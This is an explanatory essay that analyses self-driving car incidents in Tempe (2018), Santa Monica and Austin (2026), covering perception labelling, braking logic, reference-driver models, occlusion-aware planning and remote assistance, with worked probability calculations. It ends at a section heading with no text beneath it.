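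## An unidentified pedestrian: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The sensors all worked, but the software mishandled their readings.

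### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the speeds, labels and predicted paths in the table. The software labelled unknown objects "Other". The last column adds a rough estimate, based on the recorded speeds, of the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

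| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 |
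| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late |

For about four seconds, the software kept predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. The car slowed slightly towards the end of that time, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past her on the right, the direction she was walking. It didn't register an emergency until 0.3 seconds later, when that plan was no longer possible.

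The car's software delayed braking for the next second, then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The slowdown may not have begun before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### What each change of label erased

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned according to its label. For example, an object in a traffic lane labeled "vehicle" was normally assigned the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Unknown objects, labeled "other", had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

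A single position contains no information about movement. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a lane of about 4.1 metres, the width of those in Tempe, in around three seconds, so two positions a second apart would have shown Herzberg moving sideways. Each new label again left only one position in her record. At 2.5 seconds the label "bicycle" had lasted for a tenth of a second, long enough to walk 14 centimetres at that pace. The software assumed she would ride along the lane, as bicycles in a traffic lane usually do.

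Even if the software had correctly labeled the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labeling them as pedestrians. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

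Uber's planner was wrongly designed to act on the current label as if it were certain, and each time the label changed, it lost good evidence of where Herzberg was going. Such evidence can justify slowing down even when the label is in doubt. Suppose the software gives 40% to "vehicle", 30% to "bicycle" and 30% to "unknown", and that a few seconds of sideways movement make a crossing 60% likely if the object is a vehicle and 95% likely if it is either of the others. The chance that it is crossing is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 95%, or 81%, so the car should slow down without waiting to find out what the object is.

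After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation using the crash data, Uber's September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is better evidence that they fixed this fault than that the new software would handle other unusual cases.

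### Why the car held back from braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the second had passed, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

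The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered as much as the pause. At 5 m/s² per second, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking from that moment under both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 31 and 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

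Uber told the NTSB that it had suppressed braking because of false alarms. An invented example shows how common these can be even with a good detector. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the possible obstacles the software examines is real, and that the detector catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 possible obstacles, 100 are real and produce 99 alarms, while the other 99,900 produce 999. Only about 9% of the alarms are real. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake unnecessarily about ten times for each time it needed to, and other drivers might rear-end it. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, although drivers also run into cars that brake for good reason.

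The table shows what different remedies do to the same 100,000 possible obstacles.

| Remedy | Real obstacles missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| A stricter threshold, which catches 90% of real obstacles and fires on 0.1% of the rest | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Two such detectors with independent errors, which must agree | 2 | 10 | 91% |
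| The same two detectors, when either is enough | 0.01 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Waiting one second, if 90% of false alarms clear up by then | 1, but the rest are 20 metres closer at 45 mph | 100 | 50% |

The figures in favor of requiring two detectors to agree depend on the detectors' errors being independent. If one detector cannot detect a fifth of real obstacles, the pair will miss at least that fifth.

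Responding more mildly to each alarm can also reduce the harm from false ones. With the costs from the earlier example of an object on the road, a 9% chance that the object is solid gives an expected cost of 9 for driving on, 3 for braking hard and 2.7 for easing off. So even when ten alarms in eleven are false, ignoring an alarm has about three times the expected cost of responding to it. During the pause, Uber's car in effect drove on. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

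Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the pause. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph and had made other changes at the same time, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied mainly on the operator to catch its software's mistakes. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision,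 Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The operator broke Uber's rules, but her lapse was predictable. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others shows that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that the more rarely it fails, the more likely they are to miss a failure. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to brake when the software would not, but the company did little to make sure she was watching. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

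Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British test centre Thatcham Research got similar results on a track, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

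### Acting on an object without a name

Uber's later software kept an object's track when its label changed, which is a simple form of tracking objects without naming them. To avoid an object, a planner mainly needs its position, size and movement. Knowing what the object is only refines the forecast of where it will go. The tracker still has to separate objects from the road. A common method deletes the lidar points that belong to the ground and groups the rest, but it misses many smaller objects, according to *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

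Overlapping sensors help only if the software combines their measurements. Uber's car had radar, lidar and cameras covering the road ahead, and the radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed. If an object is equally likely to be moving or still, a sensor reading that is five times as likely when the object is moving raises the probability of movement to 83%. Combining it with a second such reading from another sensor raises the probability to 96%, if the sensors' errors are independent.

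Calibrated probabilities would help a planner judge how far to trust a label. Engineers can calibrate a network by adjusting its scores using examples kept out of its training. This does not help much with kinds of objects that were not in the training data, because a standard network has to divide 100% of the probability among the labels it has. Nekrasov and colleagues found that lidar models tended to give unfamiliar objects a familiar label with high confidence. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair in the road that a standard model labels as road surface.

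### How well software detects unfamiliar objects

Engineers call an input unlike anything in the training data "out of distribution" and build separate detectors for such inputs. Most of this work uses camera images. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) still described research with lidar as relatively limited.

Nekrasov and colleagues built a lidar test from 70 recorded drives past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, nearly all of which they had placed on the road themselves. A detector scores every lidar point for unfamiliarity. The main measure, average precision, reaches 100% if every point on an unfamiliar object scores higher than every ordinary point. On the hidden part of the test, Li and colleagues' method reached 61.3%, while the older methods in their comparison reached at most 5.2%. They raised random patches of road in ordinary scans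 into smooth bumps, so that the network could learn from shapes that belong to no category. They also corrected for its bias towards common categories, such as road and buildings. Their comparison omits *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which five of the same six researchers had published a few months earlier, so the tenfold gain is over older work.

The results for whole objects are much less impressive. The new method found and outlined only 26% of the unfamiliar objects in the hidden test, compared with 51% in the scenes the researchers had used for development. It may have flagged a few points on some of the others without outlining them well enough to count. An older method, MaxLogit, also found 26%, but the published scores imply that only about 1% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 40% for the new method.

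False alarms are a problem here too. To catch 95% of the points on unfamiliar objects, the new detector wrongly flags 3.3% of ordinary points. In a scan with 50 unfamiliar points and 100,000 ordinary ones, it would make about 48 correct flags and 3,300 false ones. Grouping neighbouring points removes many of the false flags, but it can also remove a small object that returns few points. The test excludes objects more than 50 metres away, a distance the Tempe car would cover in about two and a half seconds at the speed it was travelling.

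A better detector of this kind might not have saved Herzberg. Uber's software could already recognise people and bicycles, but it mishandled a person pushing a bicycle across the road. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left unexpected behaviour out of their test. A warning that an object is unfamiliar is also useful only if the planner responds with more caution. Uber's software could already label an unknown object "other", but doing so made its predictions worse because the planner treated every unknown object as stationary.

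### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the planner a set of possible labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose engineers take 999 correctly labelled objects that the network was not trained on. For each object, they record an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th, say 0.97. For each new object, the system then keeps every label with an error score of 0.97 or less, which means every label the network assigns a probability of at least 3%.

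If the new object comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among them all. There is therefore at least a 99% probability that it ranks in the first 990 and the set contains the correct label. This coverage promise holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces larger sets. If the network gave Herzberg 45% for "vehicle", 35% for "bicycle", 15% for "pedestrian" and 5% for "other", the set would contain all four labels. A planner that had to allow for every label in the set could not have ignored the possibility that she was a pedestrian.

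Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. If nine objects in ten appear by day and the sets are right for 99.8% of those, they can be right for only 91.8% of the objects at night and still reach 99% overall. Stricter guarantees also require more data. For 99.99% coverage, the method needs at least 9,999 labelled objects to set any useful threshold.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the new object doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. If the engineers collected their 999 objects by day and the car drives at night, the network's errors will probably be larger. If, say, only 80% of the scores at night are 0.97 or less, the sets will contain the right label 80% of the time, while the system still reports 99%. The engineers can repeat the procedure with objects recorded at night, but not for conditions nobody has thought of. If the label list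 has no suitable entry for an object, no set can contain the right label.

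## A child hidden by stopped cars: Santa Monica, 2026

Herzberg was in view of the Uber car's sensors for more than five seconds. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, had far less warning on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school. The car braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

### From the drop-off to the collision

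The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that the board may revise, describes the events. At about 8.30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left into 24th Street with no one inside and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. This large SUV stood between her and the approaching car.

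The car was travelling at 17 mph. She came from its left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her near its front right headlight. It stopped almost at once. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but the published facts don't establish this, because the preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph within 7 metres by accelerating gently, at about 0.9 m/s², leaving 5 metres for braking.

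The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a defect investigation five days after the collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,067 cars and examines whether the one in the collision "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children about. NHTSA later asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars recognise groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply includes only the questions, not the answers. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB seems to have reached a conclusion yet. The NTSB's case was still open in September 2026, and on 9 November a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the defect investigation but reported no result.

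### The driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB has not published one. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters a great deal if Waymo's figures are right.

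The human in this comparison is a reference driver, a model of a competent human that engineers use to judge the car. Waymo calls it NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026).

The model represents a driver who expects, for example, that the road ahead will stay clear, and who gives up that expectation as surprising evidence builds. Analysts mark by hand when the evidence begins and when it is complete. A statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of real driving converts that interval into a single response time. The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising by 30 m/s² every second to a limit of 8.3 m/s², so full braking takes just over a quarter of a second to reach. The simulation also tries braking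 while swerving left or right, and discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object beside it.

This is a demanding standard in some ways. Scanlon and colleagues concede that no real driver is so consistently attentive. They ran Waymo's system and the model driver through 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver avoided 10 and cut the risk by 84%.

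The model sets a much lower standard for driving before the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, which is last-moment braking and steering, from conflict avoidance, which is driving so that the emergency never arises. Their examples of conflict avoidance include keeping a good distance, obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions". NIEON covers only collision avoidance. For everything earlier, it copies the driving of the car under test, including its speed.

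They say this openly, and it makes sense if the aim is to compare reactions alone. But it means the human in Waymo's comparison reaches the gap in the queue at 17 mph because the car did, so the 14 mph figure can't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph.

### What a few miles per hour would have changed

As in the RSS formula, a car that holds speed *v* covers *vt* during its response time *t*, and another *v*²/2*b* while braking at a steady rate *b*. To stop within the distance *d* that it can see to be clear, it needs

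*vt* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d*

which gives a top speed of √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*) − *bt*.

Suppose the car responds in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². These values are illustrative and come from neither Waymo nor the NTSB. At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, the car travels 1.9 metres before the brakes act and 3.6 metres afterwards, a total of about 5.5 metres. If someone may appear 3 metres ahead, the top speed at which the car can still stop in time is √52 − 2, or 5.2 m/s, which is about 12 mph. The table gives the top speed for other cases.

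| Clear distance ahead | Response 0.25 s, braking 8 m/s² | Response 0.25 s, braking 4 m/s² (wet road) | Response 1 s, braking 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 9 mph | 7 mph | 4 mph |
| 3 m | 12 mph | 9 mph | 6 mph |
| 5 m | 16 mph | 12 mph | 9 mph |
| 10 m | 24 mph | 18 mph | 16 mph |

The same calculation roughly shows how close the Santa Monica car came to stopping. With the first set of values, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 5.1 metres, so the girl would have come into view about that far ahead. Stopping completely would have taken only another 45 centimetres. If the human driver in Waymo's comparison started from the same point and hit her at 14 mph, the response time would have to be about 0.51 seconds, including the time the brakes take to build up. The next table keeps the 5.1 metres and both response times, and changes only the approach speed.

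| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo's car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these figures, the car's faster reactions let it approach about 3 mph faster than a human driver could with a similar result. A human who came along 24th Street at 14 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the car did, and one at 12 mph would have missed her. The car would have missed her at 16 mph. These thresholds change by less than half a mile per hour if the car's response time is 0.4 seconds and both brake at 7 m/s². But they depend on Waymo's two impact speeds, and the calculation ignores the girl's movement. She had nearly cleared the car's front, so arriving a moment later might have been enough to miss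 her.

### Would a careful driver have been slower?

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, whose criticism of RSS came up earlier, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that anyone should expect a young child to appear from in front of a double-parked vehicle at drop-off. A careful driver would have been more cautious before the child appeared, he says, and a model that starts when the child comes into view leaves that caution out. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken a different route, and pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

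Koopman is plainly right about the model, since Waymo's own researchers describe the same limitation. It is harder to say whether the car was careless. Koopman contrasts a careful driver with a robot that keeps to the posted limit until it detects a danger, but this car was going 8 mph below the limit. It may have slowed down because of the queue, or it may have been accelerating after its turn without adjusting for the queue. Koopman acknowledges that he doesn't know whether it adapted. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

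The critics also don't provide measurements of how fast attentive drivers pass a drop-off queue. If most slow to 10 or 12 mph, the car fell short of the "careful, competent driver" standard, even though its braking was excellent. If they usually pass at 20 mph, the car did better than they do in both approach speed and braking, though it could still have done better. Cameras outside a few schools could measure this cheaply.

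Others have argued about the fleet as a whole. Leonora Camner of a local street-safety group says in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* that speeding and distracted human drivers are the bigger threat to children, and that more Waymo cars, with better street design, would make the streets safer. The Teamsters union, whose members' jobs are at stake, wants California to suspend the company's permit. Camner may well be right, but a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still go past schools too fast.

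Waymo has not answered the criticism directly, as far as its public statements show. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to the model called ReD, for Reference Driver, which it says can represent proactive avoidance, meaning how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The announcement doesn't mention Santa Monica. A news report, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), links ReD to Santa Monica and says the biggest difference from the old model is that ReD can reproduce a driver's behaviour in the run-up to a crash.

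The research behind ReD does not yet settle what a careful driver does near a school. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models a driver who keeps imagining how the next few seconds may go and prefers plans that lead to few unpleasant surprises. The driver extends the current plan as long as events match expectations, and looks for a new one when enough surprise has accumulated. The model scores plans on several things at once, including keeping a desired speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking, and avoiding or softening collisions.

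Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three conflicts: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that cuts across, and a car that fails to give way at a junction. They adjusted its settings by hand to match human behaviour in the first two, then tried the same settings on the third. The model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose, but none of the conflicts involved a pedestrian.

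Two parts of the design would matter a great deal on 24th Street. The first is the modelled driver's desired speed, which somebody has to choose. The second is the driver's assumption that other people will follow the norms of the road until there is evidence that they won't. Without this assumption, the model swerves and brakes for cars that are doing nothing wrong. Schumann and colleagues chose the relevant norms separately for each scenario. To apply the model to a school run, Waymo would have to decide what a competent driver expects of nine-year-olds climbing out of cars, and Waymo and Koopman disagree about that.

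### Assuming the worst behind every car

A planner could assume that somebody is about to run out of every gap. The car would then have to drive much more slowly than 12 mph, because a child can appear less than 3 metres away.

Suppose that a child running at 3 m/s comes into view 1.2 metres to the side of the car's path. She will reach the path in 0.4 seconds and could enter it just in front of the bumper, so the car is certain not to run into her only if it has stopped by then. If the car takes 0.25 seconds to respond, it has 0.15 seconds left to brake, which is enough to stop from 1.2 m/s (2.7 mph). In general, if the child needs *T* seconds to reach the path, the highest safe speed is *b*(*T* − *t*), where *b* is the car's braking deceleration and *t* is its response time. If *T* is no longer than *t*, no speed above zero is safe.

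At 2.7 mph, passing a 30-metre queue takes 25 seconds instead of the 4 it takes at 17 mph. That delay might be acceptable for one queue outside a school, but many city streets have parked cars along their whole length, and this planner would crawl down all of them. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds that a car that requires complete certainty may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. The RSS rule on limited visibility avoids this by letting the car assume that hidden people keep within reasonable limits.

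### Weighing the chance that someone is there

Wang and colleagues let the designer choose a small probability of failure, ε, and keep the car within it. Take Ψ to be the probability, given what the car can observe, that it will keep a minimum distance from every pedestrian over a set period ahead, hidden pedestrians included. The car may choose only actions for which

expected change in Ψ over the next step ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε))

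where η is a number between 0 and 1, and one step counts as the unit of time.

If ε is 1% and η is one half, a car with a 99.6% probability of staying safe is 0.6 percentage points above the required 99%, so it may take an action that lowers the probability by up to 0.3 points. If the probability is 98.8%, the car must take an action that raises it by at least 0.1 points, such as slowing down before the hidden area. Wang and colleagues prove that if the car starts at or above the required level and meets this condition at every step, the probability never falls below 1 − ε.

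Wang and colleagues estimate Ψ by simulating the same approach many times from a given position and speed. The simulated car drives normally while nobody is visible and brakes hard if a pedestrian appears. The estimate is the share of runs without a collision. The condition puts a linear limit on the car's acceleration, which a computer can apply in real time to almost any planner. Wang and colleagues tested the method at junctions with blocked views in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report that it balanced safety and progress better than existing methods.

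The theorem bounds a probability, so its usefulness depends on the pedestrian model and on ε. Even when ε is small, the risk can add up across a fleet. If 3,067 cars each pass ten blocked views a day with a tolerance of one in 10,000, about three of them a day may come too close to somebody. The pedestrian model also has to account for schools. A model built from average streets would greatly underestimate the chance of a child behind the Suburban at 8.30 on a school morning, and the car would then satisfy the condition while going too fast.

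Weighing the delay from slowing down against the likelihood and harm of a collision suggests how cautious the car should be. Passing a 30-metre queue at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 1.6 seconds longer, ignoring the time spent changing speed. Suppose a planner treats hitting a child as no worse than 100 hours of delay, which most people would call absurdly low. If slowing down prevents the collision, it is still worth doing whenever the chance of a child running out exceeds about one in 220,000. The car in Santa Monica had no passenger to delay, although there may have been traffic behind it.

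In principle, a planner for decisions under partial observation weighs all of this by itself. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova object in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) that planners that sample possible futures handle rare events badly. If a child runs out once in 10,000 passes and the planner samples 1,000 futures, there is a 90% chance that none includes the child. The designer can deliberately add hidden people to the samples, but then has to correct for making them more common than they are in reality.

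### Getting a better view

At a blind junction, a driver can edge forward until the side road comes into view. A car moving at walking pace gives others time to notice it and can stop within centimetres. Edging forward works less well beside a queue of stopped cars, because each gap between them becomes visible only when the moving car is almost level with it, and the next stopped car hides another gap.

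Moving away from the queue can help more. In the worst case above, one extra metre between the car and the queue means the child takes 0.73 seconds to reach the car's path instead of 0.4. That raises the top speed at which the car can stop in time from 2.7 mph to about 8.6 mph. It also lets the sensors see a little further into each gap. This works only where the road is wide enough and the opposite kerb is clear, which may not be the case outside a school at drop-off time.

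A roadside camera, or another vehicle with a better angle, could also alert the car to the girl before its own sensors could detect her. Wang and colleagues accept that such links help in some places, but they don't accept that the links will ever cover every blocked view.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

Nyberg and colleagues try to guarantee safety around hidden traffic without making the car drive very slowly. They were responding to real collisions, including three involving Waymo cars: one with a car hidden by a bus, one with a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and one with a turning vehicle hidden by an SUV.

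Their planner considers two kinds of future together. In the first, the road users it can see move as predicted, and nobody comes out of hiding. For the second, it works out every position a hidden road user could have reached, given limits on how they move. The car follows the plan that scores best in the first future, but only if at each stage it could still switch to another plan, usually braking, that avoids everyone who might be there.

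The planner also takes into account what the car saw earlier. Suppose the car sees that 40 metres of a side street are empty just before a truck blocks the view. A hidden car limited to 14 m/s would need almost three seconds to cover that distance, so the junction remains safe to cross for a short while. A planner that considers only the current view has to treat the junction as dangerous as soon as the view is blocked. Planning ahead in this way also gives a smoother ride than relying on a safety monitor to intervene, because the car eases off before it reaches the blocked view and speeds up if it then sees that the street is empty.

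For their guarantee, Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight, which Uber's software in Tempe failed to do. Their planner controls the car's speed but not its steering. They demonstrated it in a simulation of one difficult scenario.

They also guarantee safety only from hidden road users who obey the rules. That limit is reasonable for a car in a side street, because its driver is licensed and has a stop line to obey. For a child among stopped cars, the designer has to decide what counts as obeying. If the designer assumes that children wait at the edge of the queue until the road is clear, the car can pass at 17 mph without violating its safety proof and still hit the girl in Santa Monica. If the designer assumes that children may run out at any moment, the car's escape plan has to work within 0.4 seconds, which again limits the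 car to 2.7 mph.

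## Asking a person for help: Austin and San Francisco, 2025–26

The car in Santa Monica had a fraction of a second to react, but a car that has already stopped has time to contact a person for help identifying what is in front of it. Engineers call this remote assistance. The person gives the car information or advice from elsewhere but does not steer it.

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked for help and got the wrong answer. The details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7.55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

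The Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

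Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the Waymo car's offence was not unusual. But the standard is a careful, competent driver, not the average driver on the road. The car met that standard when it stopped, and it would have done better not to ask a person for help.

### Who decides, and what the helper sees

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes remote assistance for driverless trucks. Helpers can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and if nobody answers, the truck has to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

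Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to an agent, then uses or rejects the advice. Agents don't watch over particular cars, so an agent's next request probably comes from a different one. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software settles the vast majority of questions itself before an agent responds. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

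According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent can view live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software perceives, and can rewind the video. Rewinding should help the agent spot flashing lights, which look dark in some frames. But because the agent relies on the car's cameras and software, glare that hides the lights from the software may hide them from the agent too, and a 3D picture that leaves something out may mislead both. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published what the agent in Novi saw.

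Waymo stresses that its software can refuse bad advice, citing a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. That check worked because the car's own sensors had detected the cyclist. When the software asks a factual question, it has much less to check the answer against, because its own readings did not settle the matter. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, takes the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and that doubt is justified for factual answers like the one in Austin.

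The wording of the question may also have been a problem. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could answer either one.

### Weighing an answer that may be wrong

The software could still have treated the "No" as evidence rather than an instruction. In a hypothetical example, the software assigns a 90% probability to the signals being active. Helpers wrongly say "No" 5% of the time when the signals are active, and correctly say "No" 98% of the time when they are not.

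Out of 1,000 such stops, the signals are active at 900, and helpers wrongly say "No" at 45 of those. At the other 100 stops, they correctly say "No" 98 times. Of the 143 "No" answers, 45 are wrong, so after a "No" there is still about a 31% chance that the signals are active. The table gives this chance for other starting beliefs.

| Chance of active signals before asking | After "No" | After "Yes" |
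|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 98% |
| 90% | 31% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 83% | 99.98% |

Whether a 31% chance of active signals is low enough for the car to pass depends on how bad each mistake would be. Most drivers who pass a loading bus hit nobody, so suppose that one pass in 10,000 hits a child. Suppose also that a planner treats hitting a child as no worse than ten million needless waits of half a minute each, or about nine and a half years of delay. That surely understates the harm, but it still makes passing an active bus 1,000 times as bad as waiting for an inactive one. The car should then pass only if the chance of active signals is below about 0.1%. At 31%, the expected harm of passing is equal to more than 300 needless waits, and the expected harm of waiting is equal to about 0.7.

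A second helper who also said "No" would bring the chance down to 2.3%, a third to 0.12% and a fourth to 0.006%, so the car would need four. This assumes the helpers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they all watch the same video. With one helper, the rate of wrong "No"s would have to be below about one in 9,200, instead of one in 20.

Nobody outside Waymo knows what probability its software gave to the signals on East Oltorf Street being active, or whether it combined that probability with the answer. Four cars had gone by before the answer came, and a planner could reasonably count them as some evidence that the signals were off. The evidence is weak, because drivers copy one another and many were evidently willing to break this law.

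### When a question is worth asking

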